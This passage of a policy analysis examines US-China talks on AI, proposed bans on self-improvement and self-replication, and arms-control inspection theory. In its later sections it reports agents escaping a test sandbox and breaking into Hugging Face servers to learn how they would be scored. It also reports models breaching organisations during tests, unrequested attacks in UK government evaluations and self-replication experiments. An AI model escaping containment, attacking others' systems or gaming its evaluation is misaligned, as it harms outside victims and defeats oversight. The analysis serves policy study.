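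Triolo thinks each government would first need a domestic system that makes major AI companies report serious incidents. The governments would then have to decide how serious an incident must be before one tells the other, and each would probably need technical staff for this. Kyle Chan of Brookings expects them to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental AI cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. A standard based on harm would be easier to agree on than Triolo's trigger, but it would not cover a system that had copied itself to a thousand computers and done no damage yet.

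Another obstacle is that reporting an incident reveals something about what a country's most advanced systems can do and how well its companies control them. Triolo expects the channel's survival to depend on how the two sides protect this sensitive information. The channel therefore raises the same problem of trust that inspections would, but on a smaller scale.

### Different accounts of the Shenzhen meeting

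Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, during the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit. China published an account of the meeting the same day. The White House had not released one when CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* appeared, so the American version comes from what Trump and Bessent told journalists.

| Speaker or source | Occasion | What they reported on AI | What it would limit |
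|---|---|---|---|
| Trump | Shenzhen, 19 November | Guardrails discussed "on a minimal basis", without definitions | Not specified |
| Chinese account | Shenzhen, 19 November | More coordination against AI safety risks, with AI always under human control | All AI, in general terms |
| Bessent | CNBC, 20 November | Humans involved in military decisions made with SI | Military use |
| Trump | White House, 20 November | "Joint guardrails" still to come | Not specified |
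| Trump | Fox News, after the summit | "Moderate regulations for safety purposes" | Not specified |

Trump had moved from guardrails on a minimal basis to joint guardrails in about a day. "Problem is, it may be too super", he said of super intelligence at the White House, before announcing that he and Xi would "do some joint guardrails". WGCU's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) noted that nobody had explained what the guardrails would be, when the governments would negotiate them or how they would apply in each country. The report, which WGCU carried from the American broadcaster NPR, also described the announcement as a departure for a president who had insisted that regulation would help China. The announcement came during technology outages in the United States that had led Trump to replace the White House's cyber director.

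Bessent's account is the most specific, but it contains two different rules. Frudd (2026), in *Bessent*, quotes him as saying that humans should be involved in "any military decisions that SI makes" and that SI should not be "autonomous for major military actions". The first rule would forbid a warship's guns from automatically shooting down an incoming missile unless a sailor took part in the decision. The second would probably allow it, because shooting down one missile is unlikely to count as a major action.

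Bessent then gave a third version, that no major operation should begin without human involvement. Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* points out that the administration has not said whether approving a whole operation would be enough or a commander would have to confirm each strike. The governments also have to decide which operations are major, as TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* observes, and neither has explained how anyone would monitor compliance.

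China has not confirmed Bessent's version in its published account. Xi called for the two countries to guard against AI safety risks and ensure that AI "always remains under human control", according to Global Times (2026), but the Chinese foreign ministry's account did not mention limits on military systems. Both governments reported the Lima understanding on nuclear weapons, but only an American official has reported the broader rule from Shenzhen. Xi may well have agreed to it privately. But if a Chinese commander later gave a machine more freedom than Bessent described, Washington could not cite a Chinese text that the commander had violated.

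Several informal US-China deals fell apart in 2025 over similar differences about what the two sides had agreed, according to The Diplomat. Those deals concerned trade, where each government can count goods such as soybeans. A disagreement over whether a human was sufficiently involved in a military decision would be much harder to settle.

Both armed forces are also expanding their use of AI, which the understanding is supposed to govern. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command on 30 September, seven weeks before the Shenzhen meeting, to extend the American military's use of AI and drones. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that China's People's Liberation Army wants to use AI to make decisions faster, so that it can act before an adversary does. Liao supports clear limits and fears that without them, commanders under wartime pressure would come to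 rely on the machine's recommendations. A loose understanding would not prevent this, because an officer who approved every recommendation would still count as human involvement.

Trump and Xi also met President Vladimir Putin of Russia in Shenzhen that day. Their declaration, published in full in Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026), has four points, none of them about AI. The leaders repeated that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought" and promised a dialogue on nuclear risks. They did not repeat the Lima understanding that humans must control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Including it would have extended the understanding to Russia, which has more nuclear warheads than China. Putin said the declaration set no ambitious goals and would not force countries to comply, according to Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration'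 from unprecedented summit* (2026). Either the leaders could not agree to include the sentence on human control, even in a declaration with such modest demands, or nobody tried to include it.

### Does human control amount to a red line?

A system that copied itself to other computers against its owner's wishes would be outside human control. Supporters of red lines could therefore argue that both governments have accepted a ban on autonomous replication in principle and only need to write it down. This argument has some force, because an official who has promised to keep AI under human control would find it awkward to defend a right to release self-copying software.

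It is less clear what human control means for self-improvement. Suppose an American laboratory lets a model redesign its own training code while an engineer monitors it and can stop it at any time, and a Chinese laboratory requires a signature before every change. Both could truthfully report that their models are under human control. A ban on unsanctioned self-improvement might force the American laboratory to reorganise its research, and the US government would want to know exactly how before it signed. The principle of human control lets both governments avoid that discussion.

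Chinese official documents describe the danger more precisely. The first version of the country's AI Safety Governance Framework, which a national standards committee published in September 2024, lists the risk that AI could acquire outside resources on its own, replicate itself and try to take control from humans. A second version, from September 2025, made preventing loss of control one of its principles. The framework is guidance, so a company that ignores it does not automatically break the law, but because it already lists self-replication as a risk, a Chinese negotiator would not have to ask for permission to discuss it.

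China's position on autonomous weapons is a reason for caution about what such a negotiator might accept. In a paper for United Nations talks in 2018, China defined lethal autonomous weapons by five characteristics. The weapon has to be lethal, operate without human control throughout its task, be impossible to switch off, kill indiscriminately, and be able to learn and extend its own abilities beyond what people expect. A weapon with an off switch therefore falls outside the definition, however independently it chooses its targets. A government can sincerely support a ban and still define what it bans so narrowly that its armed forces give up nothing. A ban on self-improvement could restrict just as little if it covered only systems that nobody could shut down.

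The nearest American equivalent is the accord that SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic signed with the White House in September 2026. The companies have since accepted deadlines for carrying it out, according to Mediafax's *Casa Albă stabilește termene pentru companiile AI care au semnat acordul*. By 31 December each must form an internal team, hire an outside auditor to monitor the safety of its models, and announce how it will introduce internal controls. The controls are meant, among other things, to keep models from unexpectedly gaining access to digital or technical systems. By 31 January 2027 each must have minimum standards for these controls.

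A model usually has to gain access to another computer before it can copy itself there, so these controls might prevent much of what a red line on replication would forbid. But the accord is voluntary and covers only American companies. China's framework covers Chinese developers, who do not answer to Washington for following it. These domestic rules could eventually become the basis of an agreement, but neither government has yet promised the other anything about them.

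Siddiqui and colleagues looked for common ground more systematically by analysing more than 40 policy and corporate documents from both countries in their original languages. Using an adapted version of AGORA, an archive of AI laws and policies, they compared the risks the documents identified and the ways of governing AI they favoured. They found strong or moderate overlap in areas including concern about the transparency of algorithms and the reliability of AI systems, support for involving many groups in governance, and the use of AI to improve safety. Officials could discuss these subjects productively, but none of them is a ban on a capability or a limit on compute, and negotiators can't infer from a shared concern what either government would give up to address it.

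The official record therefore supports the claim that principles are easier to agree on than caps, but it gives much less support to the claim that red lines are. The understanding on nuclear weapons is the one clear example of a red line that both governments have confirmed, and it concerns a decision neither wanted to automate. They have not agreed to any caps or to any of the red lines that matter most for loss of control.

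The lack of agreement on either compute caps or behavioural red lines does not prove that the two are equally hard to agree on, because neither government appears to have formally proposed either one to the other. The existing agreements are also difficult to compare with these measures. They are principles, which were easy to agree on partly because nobody had to vote on them. Two presidents can endorse human control in a conversation, but a treaty would need the consent of two-thirds of the US Senate, and either a cap or a ban with inspections would probably require new laws to open private laboratories and data centres to inspectors.

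### What Americans want from the talks

Trump told Fox News that he was open to "reasonable" regulation, but "not if it's going to destroy trillions of dollars of value", according to Frudd. This is close to the third premise, and Trump is the person who would have to sign an agreement. A ban on letting AI start major military operations would meet his condition, but the MIRI ceiling of 10²⁴ FLOP would not. A cap well above the compute used for today's models might meet it at first, and so might a ban on self-improvement if companies did not yet depend on self-improvement.

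The president also sees AI as a contest with one winner. "Whoever wins SI wins", he told reporters on the day he announced the joint guardrails. Taking the same view, Bessent said that attacks using SI came from Chinese models and that the best defence was for American laboratories "to continue at the frontier". By this argument, a pause would be dangerous even if China observed it, because attackers could still use existing Chinese models while American defences stood still. The argument depends on his claim that the attacks come from Chinese models, and the OpenAI agents at Hugging Face are a counterexample.

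Outside the administration, R Street, a free-market think tank, supports talking to China but opposes signing anything. It fears that a partner would leave or cheat, a concern that applies to red lines as much as to caps. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a former National Security Council official, thinks September's limited results may already be close to the most the relationship will allow. In his view, cooperation is harder because China is behind but close enough to believe it can catch up. He still sees some value in the talks because they could help each government understand the risks and build a little confidence.

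The Brookings authors who warned against treating the dialogue as an arms-control negotiation have similarly modest aims. Before the Shenzhen meeting, their colleague Melanie Sisson told VOA that she didn't expect a major breakthrough, but that a small agreement could support later ones. Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology thought the most realistic goal was for the two countries to discuss how each sees the risks and what it can do at home. The Center for American Progress, a think tank close to the Democratic Party, would go further and have the governments discuss the pace of AI development. Discussing pace leads towards caps more directly than discussing incidents, because governments that want to slow development need some way to measure its speed.

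Some members of Congress want much stronger limits than any of these analysts do. Representative Yassamin Ansari, a Democrat, has called on Congress to "pause advanced AI development with urgency, and ban artificial superintelligence". Senator Mark Kelly, also a Democrat, introduced two bills in June 2026 to preserve human responsibility and judgment as the armed forces adopt AI, but Congress has not passed them. Kelly's bills resemble Bessent's military rule, while Ansari's proposal is closer to the MIRI draft.

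Democrats won control of both chambers in the midterm elections of 3 November. That improves the prospects for AI regulation, but it may not help an agreement with China. CNA quotes the economist Guo Shan as saying that Trump now has less room to deliver what he promises Xi. Even a Congress that favoured a cap could refuse China the chips it might demand in return. Voters from both parties also expressed opposition to new data centres in the midterms, but people who object to the noise or the effects on the local environment may have no opinion about a limit on training runs.

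No similar public debate about the talks is visible in Beijing. Chinese leaders have consistently asked for human control of AI, equal rights to develop it and an end to American restrictions. They have not said publicly which of these they would give up to get the others.

### Before the Miami meeting

Trump and Xi are due to meet for the fourth time in 2026 at the summit of the Group of 20 (G20) large economies in Miami in mid-December. Sources cited by Patrick (2026) in *G20 summit in Miami perfect ‘backdrop for Trump-Xi meeting’* said American planners treated the summit largely as a setting for that meeting. Trade will take up some of the time the leaders could spend on AI. The two governments still have to settle planned tariff cuts and the future of their tariff truce, according to a Reuters report carried by AsiaOne. CNA reported that the truce runs until 10 January 2027.

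The chip dispute could also take up much of the meeting. The economist Alicia Garcia Herrero advised Xi's officials to "negotiate night and day" with friendlier members of Trump's team before Miami, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*. The leaders also promised in Shenzhen to produce an action plan for a "constructive relationship of strategic stability" and to cooperate more on AI. The plan would be a natural place to put the military understanding in writing.

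Relations between the armed forces have meanwhile improved. Officials held two days of talks on crisis communication in Washington in early November, and naval officers met in Shanghai later that month to discuss dangerous encounters at sea. On 1 December Elbridge Colby, the Pentagon's top policy official, said the United States wanted strategic stability and was not pursuing "the strangulation of China". But he insisted on a favourable balance of power in the region, as reported in The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026).

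Even so, a memorandum on preventing military accidents has progressed slowly since September, partly because American officials disagree about it among themselves. Ships and aircraft are easier to define than autonomy, and both armed forces have decades of experience with collisions and near misses. If that memorandum takes months, written rules on military AI are unlikely to be ready in a few weeks.

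Britain takes over the G20 presidency at the Miami summit. Its prime minister, Andy Burnham, wants countries to agree to a "pact" on common AI standards at the next summit, in Manchester in November 2027. He would need both the United States and China to approve it. According to a Politico analysis summarised in enikos.gr's *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI*, he will probably avoid substantial moves in Miami and begin with private talks.

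## Whether red lines remain acceptable once they bind

Both governments say that AI must stay under human control, and probably neither wants a system that defies its makers. It is much less clear that neither wants AI that does AI research, because by late 2026 leading developers in both countries were trying to build it. A ban on systems that improve themselves without permission may therefore not fit the first premise of the common view, that red lines forbid what neither side wants.

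### Developers want AI that improves AI

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) sets a target of March 2028 for an automated AI researcher. In the same post, the company said it already had an "automated research intern" that can do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people set the priorities. Anthropic reported the same month that its model Claude led 26% of its AI research and development in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. People still supervised this work, and the figure is rough because Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings. In November, Meta's chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, warned that forthcoming models could automate AI research and improve themselves beyond human abilities, according to Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*.

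Chinese developers have similar plans. Zhipu AI (Z.ai) said in September that about 60% of a $5 billion fundraising round would support its next GLM models and a "fully self-training system", according to CNA's *Chinese researchers map out five-stage plan for AI to improve*. The company's notice, quoted in *唐杰发文：智谱实现了RSI的最小循环* (2026) on the Chinese news site ifeng (凤凰网), says that the next GLM will train in environments built by the previous one. Models will generate and select much of the training data, with people checking samples. Agents will invent practice tasks and the programs that mark them, and will help rewrite the software on which GLM trains and runs.

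Four days after Zhipu's announcement, researchers from ByteDance, Tsinghua University, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and other institutions published "The Last AI Built by Humans", a five-stage road map for recursive self-improvement, in which each improved system helps to produce the next. At first, an AI system carries out improvement procedures that engineers have designed. It then chooses how to upgrade itself, later decides what new information it needs, and finally keeps refining the methods of improvement themselves. Tencent's chief AI scientist has called recursive self-improvement "a very plain idea", according to jacquesthibs (2026), in *Trump on superintelligence*, a review of recent Chinese writing on the subject. jacquesthibs has the impression that Chinese companies take human-level AI seriously but not yet AI far beyond it. If so, they may see self-improvement as ordinary engineering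 and have little reason to want a ban.

Zhipu's chief executive and ByteDance's head of research signed the IDAIS Beijing red lines in 2024. Their companies' plans may not contradict the red lines, which allow self-improvement with human approval and assistance, but that depends on how strictly one reads them.

### One project under three versions of the ban

Zhipu's founder, Tang Jie, described a small case of self-improvement on 17 September. An agent running on GLM-5.3 did most of the work of putting a related model, GLM-5.3-Flash, into service on Chinese-made chips, according to *智谱创始人唐杰：递归式自我改进最小循环已出现* (吕, 2026), a report for the business news outlet Yicai. In two weeks the system's throughput, the amount of work it could do in a given time, roughly tripled. One of the agent's fixes cut the time lost to moving data from over 30% to under 1%. Tang wrote that Zhipu was still far from recursive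 self-improvement but that the smallest loop already existed. People set the goals, built the tests that told the agent whether a change had worked, and reviewed every high-risk change.

The threefold gain is measured against the first version that ran on those chips, which human engineers would also have improved. Still, the service runs on more than 100,000 Chinese chips, so a gain of this size is worth a great deal to a company that cannot freely buy better chips.

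A total ban would forbid any use of AI to develop AI. Zhipu would have to stop the whole project and have its engineers find the faults themselves. OpenAI and Anthropic would have to give up AI-written training code, AI-generated training data and models that grade other models' answers. An engineer at either company could no longer use the company's own product to debug a training program.

A rough calculation shows how the ban's effect would grow. Suppose that research makes training three times as efficient each year, and that AI does 26% of that research. If nobody replaced AI's share, the annual gain would fall to 3^0.74, or about 2.25-fold. After two years, the developer would need about 1.8 times as much compute to get the same result as without the ban. That is a modest loss compared with the effect of MIRI's ceiling, which is 1/500 of the compute used to train Grok 4.

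But if AI would otherwise make research five times as fast, one year's progress would be 3⁵, or 243-fold, instead of threefold, and the ban would leave the developer behind by a factor of 81. After two years the loss would far exceed the 500-fold gap. A shortage of chips for experiments would probably keep progress well below that, but developers who believe in their own plans would expect a total ban to set them back about as much as a very low cap.

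Neither government could plausibly accept it. President Trump has ruled out regulation that destroys "trillions of dollars of value", and much of the value of American AI companies depends on the progress they expect. China would lose one of its few ways to make up for scarce chips. The researcher Erich Grunewald said in a South China Morning Post article that Chinese researchers are very good at "squeezing performance from scarce hardware", although the shortage still holds them back. The state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory helped to write the road map, presumably without objection from Beijing.

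An approval rule would let AI do the work if a named human approved each improvement. Zhipu came fairly close to this, but reviewed only the changes it considered high-risk. If its agent made 200 changes a day and each took 15 minutes to review carefully, two weeks of changes would take 700 hours to review, which nine engineers could manage in the same two weeks. With a hundred times as many changes, the company would need about 875 engineers. But if reviewers spent only ten seconds on each change, one person could approve the original 2,800 in a day. The labor the rule requires therefore depends heavily on what counts as approval.

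Negotiators would also have to define what counts as an improvement. Training adjusts a model's weights automatically, and far too often for anyone to sign for each adjustment. MiniMax, another Chinese developer, has described a model that updates its own memory while running experiments and learns from the results. If every such update needed a signature, the later stages of the Chinese road map would hardly be possible. A more workable rule would require one approval for each new version before anyone uses it. The road map similarly says that developers should test updates in verified environments before deploying them.

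Both governments could plausibly accept such an approval rule. Chinese policy on AI agents, issued in May 2026, already says that users should keep final decision-making authority, according to CNA. American companies say that people supervise their automated research, so the rule would at first require little more than better records. It would become burdensome if OpenAI reached its 2028 target, because the main advantage of an automated researcher is that it doesn't have to wait for people. A high compute cap likewise restricts developers little when governments sign it and more as developers approach the limit.

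Each country would then wonder whether the other's reviewers were still reading what they approved. Yao Shunyu, a leading researcher at Tencent, said in January that Chinese teams can usually master a technique within months once someone has proved it works, according to ChinaTalk's *The All-Star Chinese AI Conversation of 2026* (2026). American developers know that if their laboratories showed that unreviewed self-improvement worked, Chinese ones would have strong reason to follow.

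The weakest version, an obedience rule, would forbid a system from improving itself against its instructions. Zhipu would not have to change anything. A research director could tell a model to make itself as capable as possible and leave it unsupervised, and the model would not break the rule by obeying. Both governments could sign this immediately, and no respectable developer would object. The first premise is true of the obedience rule, but the rule would not slow any self-improvement that somebody had requested.

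### Whether models have already crossed the line on copying

Nine months after scientists signed the Beijing red line on self-copying, researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai claimed that two models had already crossed it. *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line* (Pan, Dai and colleagues, 2024) tested one model from America's Meta and one from China's Alibaba. Meta's model produced a separate, working copy of itself in 50% of trials, and Alibaba's did so in 90%. The same group reported in 2025 that 11 of 32 systems could do it, including some small enough to run on a personal computer.

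Critics objected that this was not what the red line was meant to prevent. The researchers had told the models to copy themselves and given them suitable software, on computers that the researchers controlled and that already held the weights. A system escaping across the internet would have to obtain its weights, find machines powerful enough to run them, and stay running while people tried to remove it. But the Beijing wording covers ability, and a model that can copy itself when asked has at least part of that ability. If the rule covered only conduct, the experiment would not have broken it, because the researchers approved every copy.

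The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested the separate skills a model would need to spread on its own, using 20 groups of tasks in *RepliBench* (2025). The best model, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, did well on 15 groups, but on only nine when given the hardest versions of the tasks. Models had trouble passing identity checks and keeping copies running, and the institute concluded that none it tested posed a credible threat of replicating by itself. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) put success on such tests at about 60%, up from about 5% in 2023. The institute had not seen models try to replicate spontaneously and thought an attempt in the real world was unlikely to succeed.

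Those results are already old for this field. In September 2026, AISI reported on a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with its cyber safeguards switched off. In 29.2% of simulated runs, the model completed an attack that nobody had requested on targets outside its task, according to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests*. The figure for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, was 6.3%. Such attacks require some of the same skills as replication.

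The skills are also commercially valuable. Customers pay for agents that can rent servers, install software and repair it when it fails, and an agent that does all this well can probably install a copy of itself. A ban on the ability would therefore make developers withdraw or weaken some of their most useful products. Like the ban on self-improvement, a ban on copying costs more the more literally one reads it:

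| Event | Total ban | Approval rule | Obedience rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| An AI agent starts extra copies of itself when a company's service is busy | Forbidden | Allowed if one approval can cover many copies | Allowed |
| A user asks an agent to install a copy of itself on a rented server | Forbidden | Allowed if an ordinary user may approve | Allowed |
| A criminal orders a model to spread to other people's computers | Forbidden | Forbidden if only licensed operators may approve | Allowed |
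| A model copies itself out of a test against orders | Forbidden | Forbidden | Forbidden |

The total ban would interfere with normal business in the first two cases, and the obedience rule would permit the criminal's copying. An approval rule that named the permitted operators and let them give standing approvals would allow the useful copying and forbid the rest. Unlike the approval rule for self-improvement, it would not make developers give up much more as models improved, because they gain little from copies that no operator wanted. Both governments could probably accept it for models that stay on their developers' computers.

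### Open-weight models

Open-weight models don't stay on their developers' computers. China promotes these models, and Global Times' *China advances global AI governance on all fronts* (2026) presents one, Kimi K3, as a national achievement, with 2.8 trillion parameters (weights) and "available for anyone to download". A human chooses to make each download, so publishing the model does not itself break a rule that requires human approval for copying. But the developer can't know who will run the model or what they will tell it to do. A rule that made developers responsible for later copies would in practice forbid open-weight release, and China would lose more from that than the United States.

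Beijing can also point to the benefits. CNA reported that Hugging Face used GLM-5.2, an open-weight Zhipu model, to investigate the July attack on its systems after more tightly restricted American models had proved less useful. But in August, Kimi K3 got around an AISI sandbox, an isolated testing environment meant to contain it.

The size of the largest models limits how easily they could spread. At four bits per weight, Kimi K3 would take up 1.4 terabytes, so holding its weights would take 18 H100s with 80 gigabytes of memory each. To copy itself, it would need to take over something close to a small data centre each time. A model with 14 billion weights would take up about 7 gigabytes and could run on a good home computer, but it would be far less capable. Governments might therefore accept a narrow restriction on releasing models that are both small and good at spreading, although smaller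 models become more capable every year.

### Agents that broke into real systems in 2026

This danger materialised in July 2026, while OpenAI was testing how well two of its models could exploit security flaws. OpenAI had relaxed the models' safety limits to see the most they could do, but had not given them direct internet access. The agents found a flaw that let them escape the test environment, inferred that Hugging Face might hold material about the test, and broke into its servers. METR, an American organisation that evaluates AI models, found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack. The agents seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the test would score them.

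Anthropic then disclosed that three of its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured tests since April. One of the models published a harmful software package that ran on 15 outside systems, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026).

Paul Christiano, a former head of safety at the US government's main AI agency, thinks the Hugging Face attack followed almost the same course that an attempted takeover would. The difference, according to 80,000 Hours' *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (2026), was that the agents did not see humans as obstacles or aim for full control. He wants development to slow down now. Even someone who doubts his comparison can see why the incidents would make governments more willing to act. OpenAI did not want its agents to attack Hugging Face,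 and neither government benefits when a company's test spreads to someone else's computers. The first premise is convincing, at least for this conduct.

Wang Lihong, a senior official at China's cyberspace regulator, said on 1 September that models escaping their sandboxes and attacking real systems needed particular vigilance, CNA reported. China has begun drafting a mandatory national standard for the safety of AI agents. But less than two weeks after Wang spoke, the state security minister, Chen Yixin, warned that advanced American models could threaten China's critical infrastructure. An official who sees American models as the danger may want better defences against them more than a joint rule.

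The obedience rule would not have prevented the Hugging Face attack, because OpenAI had already forbidden the agents to go online directly. A duty on developers to keep test agents securely contained, with penalties if they get out, might have prevented it. This would cost developers some money and delay some tests, but it would be a much smaller burden than giving up automated research. It would also be easier to define, since an agent on someone else's server has clearly escaped containment, whereas experts could argue for months about whether a change to training code was an improvement.

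### The Qiushi article on an intelligence explosion

On 16 November 2026 *Qiushi*, the Chinese Communist Party's theory journal, published an article warning of an "intelligence explosion" in which AI could develop goals at odds with human expectations and threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan, an American specialist in Chinese AI policy, called this the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative outlet, according to jacquesthibs. The Chinese phrase, *zhineng baofa*, can also mean a looser "burst" of intelligence. The article does not call for slowing down. Some readers may take it as the journal's own view.

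Much of the content was not new. China's AI safety framework already listed self-replication as a risk, and its 2025 version added that a sudden "leap" in intelligence might come first. An expert commentary on the regulator's website said the framework was meant to guard against threats to human survival. In February 2026 the Party newspaper People's Daily (人民日报, 2026) interviewed Yi Zeng, a scientist who signed the Beijing red lines. He said it was better to slow down slightly and build solid safety foundations than to rush humanity into irreversible danger. That goes further than *Qiushi* did in November. But he was giving his own opinion, and the English version, China Daily's *Superintelligence development* (2026), carried a note that the views did not necessarily represent the newspaper's.

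In July, *Qiushi* itself had printed a commentary, *让技术永远成为人的工具* ("Let technology always be humanity's tool"; Wen, 2026), which the newsletter Sinocism translated. After the Hugging Face attack, the journal's website published *谁来背人工智能可能失控这口“锅”？* ("Who should take the blame if AI gets out of control?"; 钟, 2026). 钟 reported a growing view that the risk was real and called for clear limits on what agents may decide. 钟 also blamed American policy for giving too little attention to safety, and insisted that the answer was certainly not to refuse to develop AI.

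China's economic policy doesn't appear to have changed since the November article. Ten days later, People's Daily's *The intelligent economy* (2026) called the AI-driven economy a "new engine for China's development". The Party can hold both views because it has long held that development and security belong together. It also has its own reason to fear a system that nobody controls. Puel (2026) argues in *La grande peur de Xi face à l’IA* that China's AI race is inseparable from the need to preserve the Party's control.

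The article is therefore fairly good evidence that a Chinese negotiator could discuss an intelligence explosion without embarrassment, but poor evidence that Beijing would give up automated research to prevent one. A binding domestic rule, such as a clause on self-improvement in the new agent standard, would be a better sign of a change in policy. Beijing can impose costly delays when it wants to. In 2023, Chinese companies held back chatbots for months while the regulator finished its rules. Those rules delayed the release of finished products but did not stop companies from developing better ones.

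### Whether a vague ban could harden into a norm

Supporters of red lines can reply that an agreement need not be precise at the start. After 1945, no treaty forbade the United States or the Soviet Union from using nuclear weapons, and in 1955 President Eisenhower said he saw no reason not to use them "just exactly as you would use a bullet". Yet no government has used one in war since Nagasaki. In *The Nuclear Taboo*, Tannenwald (2007) argues that revulsion at the weapons and pressure from protesters and non-nuclear states gradually made their use almost unthinkable. A loose statement against AI that improves or copies itself might gain force in the same way.

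Fear of retaliation also helped to prevent nuclear use, and a country that lets its laboratories automate research faces no comparable threat. The nuclear line is unusually clear. The economist Thomas Schelling argued that both sides could recognise "no nuclear weapons" as a limit without negotiating, but would have struggled to agree on an acceptable number or size. Everyone can tell when a nuclear weapon has gone off, whereas outsiders can see almost nothing of research automation, which ranges from an engineer asking for help with a line of code to a laboratory with no people in it. The nuclear norm also never required either country to give up the capability, and the world's arsenals grew to around 70,000 warheads in the 1980s while nobody used one. A serious ban on self-improvement would limit what laboratories do every day.

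A norm against letting AI agents access other people's computers without permission has better prospects, because victims can often discover a breach and complain, and no respectable company gains from causing one. The incidents of 2026 may already have helped establish such a norm, much as the norm against using nuclear weapons developed after Hiroshima. OpenAI and Anthropic both reported what their agents had done, and neither defended it.

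The naval treaties provide a less encouraging example. The London treaty of 1930 limited the number and size of warships, but also prohibited submarines from sinking merchant ships without first getting the crew and passengers to safety. The prohibition had no end date, and in 1936 Japan, which was abandoning the numerical limits, reaffirmed it along with the United States and Britain. Germany joined soon afterwards. So governments found the rule on conduct easier to accept than the numerical limits, as the common view would predict. The prohibition lasted in peacetime, when obeying it required no sacrifice, but in wartime submarines could hardly obey it without exposing themselves to attack. On 7 December 1941, hours after Pearl Harbor, the US Navy ordered unrestricted submarine warfare against Japan.

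Norms also take time to form. Ten years after Hiroshima, Eisenhower could still compare nuclear weapons to bullets. OpenAI's target for an automated researcher is only about fifteen months away, though it may well miss that date. thezvi's *Quickly, There's No Time* warns against treating superintelligence in 2027 as the expected outcome, but still puts the chance of fully automated AI research by the end of 2027 at not far below half. If that is even roughly right, a vague statement signed in 2027 would have to restrain developers before any norm had formed, just as automated research was becoming most valuable to them.

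## How much inspection each kind of limit requires

A vague statement needs no inspectors, but once a limit burdens developers, each government will want to know whether the other is keeping it. According to the fifth premise of the common view, this need for verification counts against compute caps, because caps would bring foreign inspectors into data centres. The premise does not specify how much inspection a red line would need if both governments intended to enforce it.

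### Why inspection can prevent an agreement

In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2019), Coe and Vaynman use a mathematical model of two bargaining states to explain why governments seldom limit weapons, even though arms races cost both sides money. They argue that inspectors learn more than whether a country is cheating. A visit to a military base may show that it holds no forbidden weapons but also reveal how to attack it.

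In simplified form, a deal has to meet two conditions. The detection condition is

*p* × *L* > *G*,

where *p* is the chance that inspectors catch a cheat, *L* is what the cheat then loses, and *G* is the gain from cheating. The security condition is

*V* > *S*,

where *V* is what the deal is worth to the inspected country and *S* is the security it gives up by letting inspectors in. More thorough inspection raises *p*, but it usually raises *S* as well. In the full model, the inspected country's specific fear is that the other side will use what it learns to attack or to win the arms race, and so will break the deal itself.

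In an invented example, a country promises to stop building a certain weapon. Secretly building it would gain the country 40 points, getting caught would lose it 100, and the deal is worth 30. Inspectors therefore need a better than 40% chance of catching a violation, and the country will accept inspections only if they reduce its security by less than 30 points.

| Weapon | Type of checking | *p* × *L* | *S* | Outcome |
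|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large missile | Satellites only | 20 | 0 | Cheating pays |
| Large missile | Visits to declared factories | 60 | 10 | Deal |
| Large missile | Visits anywhere | 90 | 50 | Country refuses |
| Small drone | Satellites only | 5 | 0 | Cheating pays |
| Small drone | Visits to declared factories | 30 | 10 | Cheating pays |
| Small drone | Visits anywhere | 70 | 50 | Country refuses |

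A deal on the missile is possible because visits to declared factories meet both conditions. Any workshop could build the drone, so a deal on it is not possible: inspections thorough enough to catch a violation would harm the country more than the deal would benefit it.

Iraq in the 1990s was a real case of the second kind. It had suspended its banned weapons programmes by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors. The sites inspectors most needed to see included Saddam Hussein's palaces and the office that organised his personal security, while the United States was supporting attempts to overthrow him. American officials took his refusals as evidence that he was hiding weapons. An American or Chinese refusal to open an AI laboratory could lead to the same mistake.

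Better inspection methods can sometimes make a deal possible. In the early 1980s American negotiators proposed "anytime anywhere" inspections to enforce a ban on intermediate-range missiles, then realised they could not accept such inspections at home. The treaty of 1987 relied on narrower inspections. A sensor at a missile factory could show whether a missile leaving the site was of a forbidden type without revealing the design of the permitted ones. Coe and Vaynman show that if inspectors could always tell whether a country was complying, and learn nothing else, some deal would be possible however tempting it was to cheat.

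### Technologies with both civilian and military uses

In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe (2023) examined 24 military technologies to find out which ones governments have managed to limit. They compared how easily an observer can tell military from civilian uses, and how widely the armed forces and the economy use each technology. When the uses are hard to tell apart, inspectors have to look more closely, which reveals many unrelated secrets if the technology is widely used.

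Long-range missiles are easy to recognise and have few uses, so governments have had several ways to check limits on them. Civilian and military nuclear work can look much the same, but nuclear technology is confined to a small industry, and states have accepted intensive inspections of it. Drones, cyber weapons and space technology are both hard to recognise and widely used. Vaynman and Volpe call this combination a "dead zone", where almost every attempt at arms control has failed.

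General-purpose AI seems to belong there too, because the same model can do civilian and military work and a single data centre may serve banks, hospitals and ministries. A compute cap avoids part of the problem because it limits civilian and military training alike, so an inspector would need to know the size of a training run but not the model's purpose. To enforce a ban on unsanctioned self-improvement, the inspector would have to distinguish research that a person had approved from identical research that nobody had approved.

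### What inspectors would need to see under a cap

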